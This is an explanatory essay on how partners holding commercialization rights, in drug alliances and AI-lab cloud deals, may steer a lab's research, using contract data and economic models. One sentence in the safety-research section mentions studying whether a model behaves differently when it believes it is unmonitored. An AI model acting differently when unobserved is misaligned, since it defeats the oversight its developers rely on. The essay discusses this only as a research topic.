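# How a Partner's Commercialization Rights Can Reshape an AI Lab's Research Priorities

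## What are commercialization rights, and why do research firms sell them?

A commercialization right is a contractual right to sell the results of another organisation's research or build products from them. Biotechnology firms have sold such rights to drug companies for decades, universities sell them to the companies that sponsor their laboratories, and AI labs now sell them to cloud-computing companies. The buyer, or partner, supplies money in return. The partner's rights or payments may change the questions a lab works on, which is called research steering. For example, the lab might drop a line of work that the partner has no use for, or take up one that it would otherwise have left alone.

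Drug alliances offer the longest record. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually with some figures blacked out, and economists have studied these filings since the 1990s. *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2002) cites survey evidence that about a quarter of the $26 billion that American industry spent on drug research in 2000 went through agreements with outside organisations, triple the share in 1991. The paper examines 126 contracts from the 1990s in which a larger company, usually a drug maker, paid a small firm for early genetic research.

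### From signing to sale

The two companies in an alliance divide the work of making a drug. In the contracts that Robinson and Stuart studied, the research firm looked for drug targets, meaning the enzymes or receptors that trigger or block a process inside a cell, and checked that each target played a part in a disease. The drug company usually then ran the animal tests and the clinical trials in people. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, Phase 2 trials give the first serious evidence that a drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it on large numbers of patients. The drug company also manufactured and sold the drugs that passed.

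Payments follow roughly the same order. Future's *Nonbinding Term Sheet for Research* (2022), a template for such deals, begins with the upfront payment, a single non-refundable sum the partner pays on signing for technology and know-how the firm already has. Research funding covers staff and other costs as the work goes on; Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, agreed to give the small biotechnology firm Cadus up to $4 million a year for three years. A milestone payment is due when the project reaches a step named in the contract, such as the start of a Phase 1 trial or the first $100 million of sales. Royalties, a percentage of sales, come last and only if there is a product. All 126 contracts staged the partner's spending in some such way, so that the partner could stop after a bad result without having paid for the whole project.

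In return, the partner gets a licence or an option. A licence is permission to use a technology. An option is the right to obtain a licence later, on terms the parties fix at the start, so the partner can see some results before committing. Either can be exclusive, meaning the owner promises not to give the same permission to anyone else. Some exclusive licences also bar the owner from using its own invention.

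Exclusive rights normally have limits, such as territory and field of use, which means the purposes the licence covers. For example, a firm could license a molecule to one partner for cancer and keep the right to develop it for arthritis. The model *Patent License Agreement* that the US National Institutes of Health uses for its own inventions has a separate appendix where the parties specify both limits.

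The parties usually agree on these terms before there is anything to license. Robinson and Stuart found this odd, since contract theory would more naturally have the two sides bargain after a discovery. This timing matters for research steering because the lab knows roughly what each kind of result will earn before it makes most of its choices about what to study.

### The Gilead and Galapagos agreement

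In July 2019 the American drug company Gilead signed a ten-year agreement with Galapagos, a Belgian biotechnology firm with more than 500 scientists. As Gilead (2019) announced it, the deal covered six molecules in clinical trials, more than twenty programmes at earlier stages, and everything Galapagos would begin during the term. Gilead obtained rights outside Europe and Galapagos kept Europe for itself. The contract is public, with some figures removed, in Galapagos' *Form 6-K* (2019), a filing with the SEC. Its main financial terms were these:

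| Payment | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | Soon after the deal took effect | $3.95 billion |
| Option fee | Each time Gilead takes up a programme | $150 million ($250 million for one osteoarthritis drug) |
| Milestone payment | If US regulators approve a lung-fibrosis drug | $325 million |
| Royalty | On Gilead's net sales of each drug it licenses | 20% to 24% |
| Development costs | After Gilead takes up a programme | Half each |

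Most programmes follow the same process. Galapagos chooses a line of research, pays for it, and sends Gilead regular reports. When the first Phase 2 trial ends, Galapagos gives Gilead a full package of trial data, and Gilead then has a limited time to decide whether to exercise its option. If it pays the $150 million, the companies develop the drug together and each sells it in its own territory. Gilead's licence in its territory is exclusive even against Galapagos, so Galapagos could not sell the drug in the United States. If Gilead declines or lets the time run out, it loses its rights to the programme, and Galapagos may do as it likes with it.

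If a drug had net sales of $1 billion a year in Gilead's territory, Galapagos would receive between $200 million and $240 million a year in royalties. Gilead would keep the rest, but would have to pay for making and selling the drug from that share. Only the two drugs furthest along carried milestone payments after the option fee.

The deal was far larger than is typical. The contracts in Robinson and Stuart's sample were worth around $40 million on average, including payments that might never fall due, and only 35 of the 126 included an upfront payment. Gilead's option was also unusually broad. It covered programmes that Galapagos bought from other companies as well as those it started itself, and seven years later the companies were negotiating over that breadth. Galapagos (2026) announced in March that Gilead was prepared to exempt $500 million of Galapagos's own cash from the 2019 agreement.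 Galapagos could use the money to "acquire, initiate or develop research programs, independently from Gilead", or spend up to $150 million of it on payments to shareholders, including share buybacks. The companies signed a binding agreement on 31 March, as Galapagos (2026) reported in its first-quarter results. Galapagos evidently valued the freedom to do research outside the option, but the exemption does not show whether the option had ever led the firm to avoid a particular project.

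### Four kinds of right

A partner can have a share of a lab's profits, a licence to sell, a vote on company decisions or a say over research, and can hold any of these without the others. People often describe a partner as "controlling" a lab, or as having "bought into" it, but these phrases don't distinguish among the four.

A company can receive a share of profits or a royalty without having the right to sell the product. In a profit share, the partners divide what remains after costs. Gilead and Galapagos, for example, agreed to split the profits on filgotinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, equally in five European countries. A royalty is a percentage of sales, regardless of costs. Under the two companies' 2026 plan for a drug from Ouro Medicines, Gilead would hold the sales rights everywhere except Greater China, and Galapagos would receive 20% to 23% of Gilead's net sales without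 the right to sell the drug itself.

A partner can hold a licence to sell without owning any of the lab. In about a third of the contracts that Robinson and Stuart examined, the partner bought no shares in the research firm.

Shares and board seats carry votes on matters that affect the whole company, such as who runs it, whether it merges and how it raises money. Gilead raised its holding in Galapagos to about 22% and gained the right to nominate two directors. It also agreed for ten years not to seek a takeover or go above 29.9% of the shares, with limited exceptions. Many partners get less. When the German company Bayer bought just over $96 million of shares in the genetics firm Millennium, it received the right to send someone to board meetings twice a year. Fewer than one in five of the deals with research firms not yet on the stock market included a board seat, and none gave the partner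 a majority.

A say over research is the power to decide which projects go ahead, who staffs them and when they stop. Lawyers and economists call a contractual power to make a particular decision a control right, and the number a partner holds varies widely between contracts. Gilead held few over Galapagos's early research. Galapagos ran its programmes "in its discretion and at its sole cost and expense" until the end of Phase 2. A joint steering committee, which began with four members from each company, could discuss those programmes and decided whether the trial data were complete. The committee approved a programme's research plan, budget and later trial designs only after Gilead took up the programme.

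In many smaller deals, by contrast, the partner was closely involved in the laboratory but had no seat on the board. Of the 126 contracts, 57 fixed the number of full-time staff on the project, and 16 named particular people who had to work on it. Robinson and Stuart's explanation is that a venture capitalist funds a whole firm, whereas a drug company funds one project in a firm that may have several others, and wants to be sure that its money and its scientists stay on that project.

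The size of a partner's shareholding is a poor guide to its influence on research. Gilead had an option on nearly everything Galapagos might discover and a large block of votes, but very little formal power over what Galapagos studied first. If such a deal steers research at all, it probably does so through what the lab expects to be paid for.

### Why a research firm sells

The most obvious reason research firms sell commercialization rights is that they need cash, since clinical trials take years and cost far more than a small firm can earn before it has a product. Firms also need people who can run large trials, deal with regulators in many countries and persuade doctors to prescribe a drug, and a laboratory can be good at biology without having those skills. Law Insider's *Collaboration and License Agreement*, a contract involving the drug company Ono, describes such an exchange in its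 opening clauses. One company has a platform for making a new kind of protein, while Ono has expertise in developing, marketing and selling drugs and wants a time-limited option on what the platform yields. Onno van de Stolpe, the chief executive of Galapagos, gave similar reasons in 2019, citing Gilead's capital, expertise and infrastructure.

A firm could get all of these by selling itself, but selling rights lets it remain a separate company. Galapagos had a standstill agreement to protect its independence. It also used the deal to expand its own role in selling filgotinib in Europe, so that it could depend less on a partner's sales force in future. The arrangement can also appeal to the buyer. Fierce Biotech's *Gilead inks $5B upfront deal to gain broad access to Galapagos' pipeline* reports that some analysts who had spoken to Gilead's managers compared the deal favourably with buying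 Galapagos outright.

In *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, Merges and Lerner (1997) found across 200 contracts that research firms in better financial health kept more of the control rights. A lab that signs when it is short of money is therefore likely to give up more say over its work than one that can afford to wait.

AI labs sell similar rights, chiefly for computing power and capital. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the three companies had obtained varying mixtures of equity, revenue shares, and consultation, control and exclusivity rights, while the labs received investment and discounted computing.

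### When the partner does nothing

Unlike a one-off sale of equipment, an exclusive licence creates the risk that the partner will hold the rights to a technology without developing it, a practice known as shelving. The partner may have lost interest or have a rival product of its own. Meanwhile, the licence prevents anyone else from bringing the technology to market.

One of the two main remedies in contracts is a diligence obligation, a duty to keep developing the technology, often worded as "commercially reasonable efforts". Many of the contracts Robinson and Stuart sampled obliged the drug company to pursue the alliance's drugs with the same vigour as its own, but people in the industry told them there was no explicit mechanism for checking this. The NIH licence is more concrete, with appendices for performance benchmarks and a commercial development plan.

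A reversion right returns the technology to the research firm if the partner stops work. Ownership went back to the research firm after termination in 75 of the 126 contracts, though some made exceptions, for instance where the research firm had broken the agreement. An option requires fewer such terms until the partner exercises it. When Gilead passes on a programme, for example, Galapagos already owns the technology and Gilead's claim ends.

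### Basic research and safety research

Basic research is work aimed at understanding something, with no particular product in mind. A biologist who traces a gene's role in a disease to understand the disease is doing basic research, but she wouldn't be if she ran the same experiments because a partner had ordered ten drug targets, even if she learned as much.

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Some of it also improves products. FTC staff describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to align a chatbot's responses with human preferences. People rank a model's answers, and developers use the rankings to train the model towards the answers people prefer. A chatbot that does what its users want is also easier to sell, so a partner with the right to sell it has its own reasons to want that research done. The partner has much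 less of a direct reason to want a study of whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is not being monitored, particularly if the result could delay a release.

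## Why would a right to sell results change what a lab studies?

A partner's right to sell a lab's results may influence what the lab studies, though it does not by itself let the partner direct the research. The right changes who profits from a discovery, and the payments that come with it reward some kinds of work more than others. Economists have modelled these two influences separately, and they can have opposite effects on what the lab studies.

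### Who owns the results

Nobody can describe an invention exactly before it exists. *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) builds a model of research contracts around this problem. A contract can state who will own the results, but it cannot list and price every possible result, so ownership determines much of what each side eventually earns.

Aghion's lecture *Incitations à innover* (Collège de France, 2016) sets out a simple form of the model. A lab puts effort *e* into a project, and a customer, such as a company that will sell the invention, invests *E*. The probability of success, *p*(*e*, *E*), rises with both, and a success is worth *V*. Neither side can prove to a court how much the other contributed, so the contract cannot demand the right amount of effort.

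If the customer owns the results, it can use the invention without the lab's consent or further payment. It collects all of *V* and invests accordingly, while the lab has no financial reason to try, so its effort *e* falls to zero. If the lab owns the results, the customer needs the lab's permission and the lab needs the customer's sales force, so they bargain after the discovery and split *V* equally. With half of *V* to gain, each makes some effort, but less than would be best for the project.

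Ownership should therefore go to the side whose contribution matters more. Aghion argues that the researchers' effort matters relatively more in basic research, which would explain why universities and independent laboratories do most of it. He also argues that companies tend to do applied research in house because their own investment matters more there.

A lab that is short of cash may not get ownership of the results even when its ownership would make the project more valuable. Suppose a success is worth $100 million, and its probability is 20% if the partner owns the results and 30% if the lab does. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the project is worth $20 million on average under partner ownership, all of it to the partner. Under lab ownership it is worth $30 million, or $15 million to each side. The partner would lose $5 million by letting the lab own the results, so a lab with enough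 money could pay the partner that amount to agree and still gain $10 million. A lab with no money can't make that offer. If the partner has the stronger bargaining position, it will keep ownership, and the project will be worth $10 million less than under lab ownership.

Actual alliances are less extreme, since the lab usually keeps a royalty and sometimes the right to sell in a particular territory. Galapagos kept both, so it still had good reason to want its drugs to succeed.

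Evidence from biotechnology supports the model's implications about cash better than its implications about basic research. Lerner and Merges tested the model directly in *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998), the journal version of the 200-contract study. They found that financially stronger firms kept more control, as the model predicts, but their results on project stage were ambiguous. Aghion calls it surprising that partners seemed to get a large share of the rights in early-stage projects, where the lab's effort should matter most. One of his explanations is that drug research needs so much money, even at the start, that finance outweighs everything else.

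Lerner and Tsai's *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2000) examines the outcomes of 200 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. Agreements that firms signed when shareholder funding was scarce and that gave the partner most of the control were significantly less successful than the rest. This may be because weaker firms signed worse deals in bad years. But the parties were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate these agreements if markets recovered, as one would expect if a lack of cash had forced firms to accept the original terms.

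The model covers how hard each side works on a given project. It doesn't directly cover which questions a lab studies, but it implies that a lab that has sold most of its claim on one project has a reason to put its best people on another.

There is also evidence that secure rights for the paying side can make research broader. In 2004 a Texas appeals court ruled that an employee's idea for a software program belonged to his employer, Alcatel, although he said he had developed it in his own time. *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, 2025) compares inventors affected by the ruling with colleagues at the same employers in nine states whose laws protected such inventions. The affected inventors' patents drew on work from a range of organisations about 3% wider, and were later cited by a range about 5% wider. The paper argues that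 employers who fear losing an inventor to a rival keep that inventor on projects of little use elsewhere, and that the ruling reduced this fear. These are small effects among employees, and a patent that draws on many sources need not be basic research. Still, a partner with weak rights might also have reasons to narrow a lab's work.

### Paying for one task out of two

Payments can redirect a lab even if ownership stays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. If a teacher has limited attention, a reward for one task gives the teacher a reason to spend less time on the other.

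In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and how hard the worker finds the work depends only on the total effort. The worker will do both tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If the employer can measure only one task, any bonus for that task makes it the better use of every hour. They apply this to a builder who can finish quickly or pay attention to detail. If the house is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even when the client can measure speed perfectly well.

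Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people get some satisfaction from working, up to a limit, so the builder still works when paid a fixed sum. Within that limit, the builder does not mind which task comes first and is willing to follow the client's wishes. The result depends on this assumption, because removing the bonus for speed would achieve nothing if nobody would do careful work without a bonus for it.

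Drug alliances pay for things that are easy to verify, such as the start of a trial or a dollar of sales, and rarely for a better understanding of a disease, which is much harder to measure. The school wants its pupils to be curious as well as numerate, so it has a reason to keep test bonuses small. A partner that wants only a drug has no such reason, and may be paying specifically to shift the lab's effort.

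Holmstrom and Milgrom identify other ways to protect the unmeasured task. An employer can give the two tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one doesn't draw time from the other. It can also restrict outside work, which is most useful when it has no good measure of the work it wants. Drug companies use such restrictions because they often have the opposite worry, that scientists will spend the partner's money on their own work. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) combines the multitask model with ownership to show how an option to terminate can discourage this.

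### Share and amount

A small example shows how the pressure works. Let a lab have 100 units of effort, to split between product work *x* and basic or safety work *y*. It chooses the split that maximises

*a*√*x* + *c*√*y*,

where *a* and *c* stand for how much the lab gains from each kind of work. The gain could be money, but it could also be reputation or the satisfaction of finding something out. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before.

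At the best split, moving effort from one task to the other gains nothing. The last unit of product work adds *a*/(2√*x*) and the last unit of basic work adds *c*/(2√*y*). Setting these equal gives *x*/*y* = (*a*/*c*)². Because of the square, a moderate change in rewards can produce a large change in how effort is split.

If *a* and *c* are both 1, the lab splits its 100 units of effort evenly. If a partner's payments for products raise *a* to 2, the ratio becomes 4 to 1, so product work takes 80 units and basic work falls to 20. If the partner's money also enlarges the lab to 250 units, the ratio is still 4 to 1, but basic work returns to 50.

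| Situation | *a* | Total effort | Product work | Basic or safety work | Basic or safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Payments for products | 2 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Payments for products and a larger budget | 2 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| Larger budget only | 1 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 50% |

So a deal can reduce the share of basic work without reducing its amount, and anyone studying such deals has to measure the two separately. Which matters more depends on the purpose. The amount matters if curing a disease takes a certain number of experiments. But if safety researchers have to test every new product, the share matters too, because in the third row they have four times as much product work to test and no additional staff.

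The growth needed to maintain the amount of basic work rises quickly with the reward. To keep 50 units for basic work, the lab needs about 163 units in total when *a* is 1.5 and 500 when *a* is 3.

The last row of the table shows why the form of payment matters. An upfront payment increases the budget without changing *a*. A royalty or an option fee depends on results, so it raises the reward for product work before it brings in any cash. Gilead's deal with Galapagos included both kinds of payment.

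The deal's effect also depends on what the lab would have done without it. A lab that would have shrunk to 40 units without a partner would have done only 20 units of basic work, the same as in the second row. A comparison with the year before the deal would show a loss of 30 units, even though the deal caused none of it.

Giving a partner selling rights can even lower *a*. A lab with no sales force gains from a royalty, because 20% of a partner's sales is far more than it could earn alone. But a lab that could have sold the product itself gives up most of the profit. If *a* falls to 0.5, the best split is 20 units of product work and 80 of everything else. This is another form of Aghion and Tirole's weak incentive, and it would steer the lab away from the partner's products. People who fear that a partner will pull a lab towards products, as many do, are therefore assuming that the deal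 makes products more rewarding to the lab than before.

Thursby, Thursby and Gupta-Mukherjee (2007), in *Are there real effects of licensing on academic research?*, also found that basic research can lose share while growing in amount, using a more detailed model. They simulated a university scientist's career over 30 periods, in each of which the scientist divides 100 units of time between basic research, applied research and leisure. Allowing the scientist to earn money from licences always raised the ratio of applied to basic work. In most versions of the model it also raised the amount of basic work, because the extra time came out of leisure. Most organisations can't get much extra time from their staff's leisure, but they can hire. The result would not carry over to a lab limited by something money cannot quickly buy, such as a few senior scientists.

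### What the example leaves out

The example treats the lab as a single decision-maker, but its researchers have their own preferences. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, cite economist Scott Stern's study of biologists who had several job offers. The jobs that gave them some freedom to choose or publish their research paid roughly 20% to 30% less. A lab that moves from an even split to 80/20 may therefore have to raise salaries or lose some of its scientists, so it has a reason to shift less. In the example, researchers who care about basic work make *c* larger.

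The same preference can harm basic research once a company picks the projects. Aghion and colleagues imagine an applied project two stages from a product and a basic one five stages away. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one at university salaries but still lose money at company salaries, because its payoff is so distant and uncertain. A company that could decide would then put every scientist on the applied project.

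They also give a numerical example with eight stages, in which each scientist has a 10% chance of completing a stage and, for simplicity, university scientists cost nothing. The whole line of research has a 7.8% chance of success if universities do the first three stages. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4%, mainly because the company hires only about two people for the next stage. Much of that drop comes from assuming that university labour is free. The argument applies to partners with control rights over project choice, so it would not cover Gilead's position in Galapagos's early research.

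Some safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also helps to sell products. A partner's payments then raise *c* along with *a*. If *a* rises to 2 and *c* to 1.5, the lab splits 100 units 64 to 36 instead of 80 to 20, so the shift is much smaller. If both double, the split doesn't change. Grouping everything in *y* as "basic or safety work" can hide changes within that group, because the average could hold steady while the lab cut studies with no commercial use and expanded those with one.

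Basic and applied work can also inform each other. A better understanding of a disease suggests new drug targets, and a failed drug can reveal something about the disease. Thursby and colleagues compared three possibilities. When applied work was pure development and added nothing to knowledge, licensing reduced basic effort in the middle of a career and generally left the stock of knowledge lower. When each kind of work made the other more productive, basic effort was higher throughout the career, even though applied work overtook it after the fifth period. When applied work added to knowledge without making basic work more productive, total research output still did not suffer. These results are averages over many assumed values, and adding a tenure system changed some of them, but they show that the effect of licensing on knowledge depends heavily on whether applied work adds to knowledge.

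A lab that keeps its findings to itself weakens this flow. Aghion considers a first invention that leads to a second. If the lab owns the first, it works harder on it but may hesitate to tell its partner what it has learned, in case the partner competes for the second.

### What the evidence should show

If these models describe real labs, several things should follow:

- The share of product work should rise after a deal that ties large payments to products. It should rise less after a deal of the same size that pays mostly upfront. If the two kinds of deal have the same effect, the payments are probably not the cause.
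- The amount of basic work should fall mainly where the budget grows little. A fall in labs that have also grown several times larger would suggest that something stronger than payment is at work, such as a partner's veto.
- Work that is hard to measure and does little for products should lose most. At an AI lab, research that makes a chatbot more useful should hold up better than research that could delay a release. Equal cuts to both would count against the multitask account.
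- Labs that sign when they are short of money should give up more control and should try to recover it when their finances improve. The biotechnology studies already support this prediction.
- Basic projects should close outright more often where the partner chooses projects than where it can only sell the results.
- The lab's effort should shift back if the partner's rights expire or the payments stop. A move towards products that began well before the deal, and continued at the same pace after it, would be evidence against steering.

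Testing these predictions requires a measure of what researchers work on, and convenient measures can mislead. Universities count the inventions that their scientists report for possible licensing, but Thursby and colleagues point out that a rise in these reports may mean only that scientists have become more willing to license work they would have done anyway. Comparisons between labs can also mislead, because labs choose their partners. A lab that already plans to build products is more likely to sell the rights to them, and it may do less basic research than other labs even if its partner has no influence.

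## How much control do drug companies gain over their partners' research?

Drug companies usually gain broad powers over what happens to a discovery, but they much less often gain the power to choose what a research firm studies. Lerner and Merges examined 200 alliances that biotechnology firms formed between 1980 and 1995 with drug companies or other biotechnology firms. For each contract, they recorded which of 25 control rights the partner held. They left out rights that appeared in almost every contract or in almost none.

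### What the contracts allow

Lerner and Merges list how often each right appears alongside each of the others, and those percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Right held by the partner | Approximate share of contracts |
|---|---|
| Shelve a project | 93% |
| Sell the product alone | 81% |
| Buy the research firm's publicly traded shares | 77% |
| Own part of the patents | 72% |
| Manufacture the product | 63% |
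| Manage clinical trials | 57% |
| Delay publications | 35% |
| End the alliance without giving a cause | 32% |
| Sit on the research firm's board | 21% |
| Block publications | 19% |
| End particular projects | 12% |
| Control the alliance's top committee | 6% |

Several of the most common rights concern testing, making and selling a drug, areas where a large company has most of the experience. Direct power over the research is rarer, and only about one contract in eight let the partner end particular projects.

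Nearly all the drug companies could shelve a project. Shelving happens after a discovery, but the prospect of it could also affect what a lab chooses to study. A lab that depends on royalties earns nothing from a shelved drug, so it has a reason to avoid projects that would compete with the drug company's existing products. Publication rights could have a similar effect, because a scientist who hopes to publish has less reason to pursue a question if the company can block the paper.

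On average the partner held about nine of the 25 rights. This count gives a board seat the same weight as the right to run patent lawsuits. Haeussler and Higgins (2012), in *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances*, criticise earlier studies for treating rights as equal and independent. Their survey found that biotechnology firms wanted bundles of rights that matched their own skills. A research firm may be better off leaving a patent lawsuit to a partner with a large legal department. A partner with twelve rights therefore doesn't necessarily have more say over research than a partner with six.

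### Poorer firms give up more

Across the 200 alliances, partners tended to hold fewer rights when the research firm had more cash. The correlation was −0.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Lerner and Merges also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Each extra $100 million of the research firm's shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) was associated with about 1.1 fewer rights for the partner. The result barely changed when they accounted for the year of signing, or when they dropped four rights that tended to appear together with others.

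The effect is reliable but small. Repligen, a biotechnology firm considerably richer than the average one in the sample, had $41 million in assets. The regressions predict that two firms whose assets differ by that amount would differ by less than half a right. They also leave at least 90% of the variation between contracts unexplained.

Lerner and Merges found that more patents went with more control for the partner when the research firm had little money, and with less when it had plenty. They thought this raised doubts about whether the parties had designed their alliances to create the most value. The pattern would make sense if partners most want to control valuable technology and a firm with little money can't refuse.

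### ALZA and ImmuLogic

Some cases are far more extreme than the averages. ALZA, a Californian company that developed new ways of delivering drugs into the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank when it signed with the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978, and it was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. It had also broken the terms of several loans, and it could not sell shares to the public because of market conditions.

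Ciba-Geigy gained almost complete control of ALZA. It took eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes, and a super-majority on the joint board that approved research projects. It could license and manufacture any current or future ALZA product and veto alliances with other companies. Lerner and Malmendier report that Ciba-Geigy could guide 90% of ALZA's research through review panels that its representatives dominated.

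ALZA's scientists nevertheless kept asking to work with other companies. Ciba-Geigy's representatives eventually approved most of these requests, but took so long that the scientists began to bypass the panels and approach senior Ciba-Geigy executives. Some researchers ignored their instructions. The contract required detailed reports, but Ciba-Geigy found this requirement very difficult to enforce. It also worried that ALZA's scientists were publishing valuable technology, or findings that its competitors could use. It became reluctant to share its own work on drug delivery. In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA.

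Lack of cash may not fully explain these terms. Lerner and Merges note that ALZA's leaders had shown little ability to direct research during the 1970s, so Ciba-Geigy may have seen little benefit in leaving them in charge.

In March 1991 ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, was choosing between an alliance and a stock-market listing. It feared that a drug company would drag out the talks until ImmuLogic had almost run out of money and then demand concessions, so it went public in May. In December it announced an alliance with the drug company Marion Merrell Dow. The trade magazine *In Vivo* called the deal "a partnership in fact as well as name". ImmuLogic kept numerous control rights, including an equal role in planning the American marketing.

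The two deals were nearly fourteen years apart, and the firms differed in many ways besides how much cash they had. The right that Lerner and Merges single out for ImmuLogic also concerned marketing, and an equal say in marketing doesn't necessarily give a firm more freedom in its research. ALZA's experience is more direct evidence of how far a partner can steer research. Ciba-Geigy could slow ALZA's outside projects, but even with eight of eleven board seats it could not get the scientists to follow its plans.

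Who gets control probably depends on more than bargaining strength. Häussler (2006), in *Can't Buy Me Rights!*, studied 30 alliances between German biotechnology firms and drug companies. The drug companies tended to give up the most important rights where success depended on the biotechnology firm's effort, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. These rights included patent ownership and the freedom to develop the technology further after the alliance ended.

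Häussler also argues that the American studies measure bargaining strength too roughly, by the supply of outside capital, and ignore how much the drug company wants the product. Two managers at large drug companies told her they used to receive a bonus for each deal they closed on attractive terms. After many joint projects failed, companies began to look for terms that would motivate both sides. Her study covers only thirty alliances, and the firms were only about five years old on average, but it suggests that some drug companies gave up control because they expected better research in return.

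### A contract that discourages side projects

Ciba-Geigy tried to supervise ALZA's scientists directly. Lerner and Malmendier study another approach, in which the partner makes side projects unprofitable for the lab.

The partner worries about cross-subsidization, in which the research firm uses the partner's money for other projects. The firm might put the partner's scientists to work on a drug it owns outright, or on an alliance with someone else. It might also run extra experiments to satisfy a leading journal when it already has enough evidence to approach the regulator. These disputes sometimes reach court. In 1993 the biotechnology firm Alkermes sued its partner Cortex, alleging that Cortex's research on a treatment for spasms in the brain's blood vessels violated Alkermes's exclusive right to neurological uses.

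In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the lab has no spare cash and the partner pays for the research. The lab then chooses between narrow and broad research. Narrow research concentrates on the partner's product, while broad research neglects it somewhat but yields more of other benefits, such as scientific reputation and discoveries that could lead to other drugs. The partner can see which kind the lab has done but can't prove it to a judge, so a clause that simply banned broad research couldn't be enforced.

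Suppose that the research costs the partner $30 million and that the results have these values:

| | Narrow research | Broad research |
|---|---|---|
| Product, if the alliance continues | $100 million | $60 million |
| Product, if the partner terminates | $80 million | $48 million |
| Other results, if the lab owns them | $20 million | $80 million |
| Other results, if the partner owns them | $4 million | $16 million |

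Termination lowers the product's value because the partner loses the lab's help. The other results are worth less to the partner than to the lab because the partner is less able to build on them.

Under a contract with no right to terminate, the partner owns the product and the lab owns everything else. The lab does broad research because that earns it $80 million instead of $20 million. The partner gets a product worth $60 million and makes a profit of $30 million.

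Now suppose the partner may terminate whenever it likes and takes the other results if it does. After broad research, the partner would have $60 million by continuing and $64 million by terminating, so it terminates and the lab gets nothing. After narrow research, the partner would have $100 million by continuing and $84 million by terminating, so it continues and the lab keeps its $20 million. The lab can work this out in advance, so it does narrow research and the partner never terminates.

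With other numbers, the partner might prefer to continue even after broad research, so its threat to terminate would not be credible. Requiring the partner to pay the lab only if it continues solves this problem. The partner might instead be tempted to terminate after narrow research and keep the lab's results, and a payment due on termination discourages that.

In the example, switching from broad to narrow research raises the partner's profit from $30 million to $70 million but lowers the total value for the two sides from $140 million to $120 million. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, a lab that is short of cash cannot pay the partner to accept the more valuable arrangement.

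The contract can also allow research that would not otherwise happen. If the project cost $70 million, a partner that expected broad research would refuse to fund it, because the product would be worth only $60 million. With the right to terminate, the partner could expect a $100 million product and would fund the project. The lab would still produce other results worth $20 million, which is more than it would have produced on this project without a deal.

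Either way, the contract is meant to stop research that the lab values and the partner does not. It steers the lab's research without giving the partner a vote on any project, but the partner has to know what the lab is doing, and Ciba-Geigy often had trouble finding out. The model also treats the lab's effort as a single choice, so it doesn't cover a firm that keeps separate staff and money for its own research.

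### Do real contracts fit the model?

Drug companies often told the economists Lerner and Malmendier that a right to terminate was their only remedy when the research could not be specified in advance. To see whether contracts follow this pattern, the two collected 580 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 2001.

They first checked whether research firms and their partners had different interests. In a random sample of 100 agreements, the research firms' patents cited an average of 26.9 sources other than patents, mostly journal articles, compared with 13.7 for the partners' patents. The two groups cited other patents at similar rates, so the research firms were not just citing more of everything. The median research firm had also signed four other research agreements in the previous three years, so it had plenty of other uses for a partner's money.

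Lerner and Malmendier then compared agreements that named a lead product, such as a particular molecule, with agreements that did not. The model predicts that partners will rely more on termination in agreements without a lead product, because a contract can list the experiments that a known molecule needs but not those that a search for promising drug targets will need.

Almost every agreement included some right to terminate, and 39% gave the partner a right that Lerner and Malmendier class as unconditional. They count termination for breach of contract as unconditional because the research firm would have to go to court to contest it. The share would be lower if breach counted as a condition.

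Only 11% of agreements combined an unconditional right with broad ownership of the results, as in the model. The combination appeared in 15% of the agreements that named no product and 9% of the rest. After controlling for finances, patents and other factors, Lerner and Malmendier estimated that the odds of the combination were roughly twice as high when an agreement named no product.

Wanting a way out of uncertain projects does not seem to explain why partners more often got both termination rights and broad rights to the lab's discoveries in agreements without a product. If that were the reason, termination rights on their own should also have been more common in these agreements. They were not, and neither were contracts that gave the partner broad rights after a specific event such as bankruptcy. A partner that only wants to be able to leave has no obvious reason to claim the lab's other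 discoveries when it does.

Bargaining power is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a firm with no product to show may have to accept harsh terms. Lerner and Malmendier note that the pattern was stronger among firms that prestigious investment banks had taken public, which presumably had more bargaining power than most. But the difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence against it.

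Some partners probably write contracts to discourage side projects, though only about one agreement in nine had the full combination. The true share may be higher, since public filings over-represent large firms, which need such terms less. The study compares only contracts and does not measure whether the firms that signed them did less research of their own.

### Did alliances under partner control do worse?

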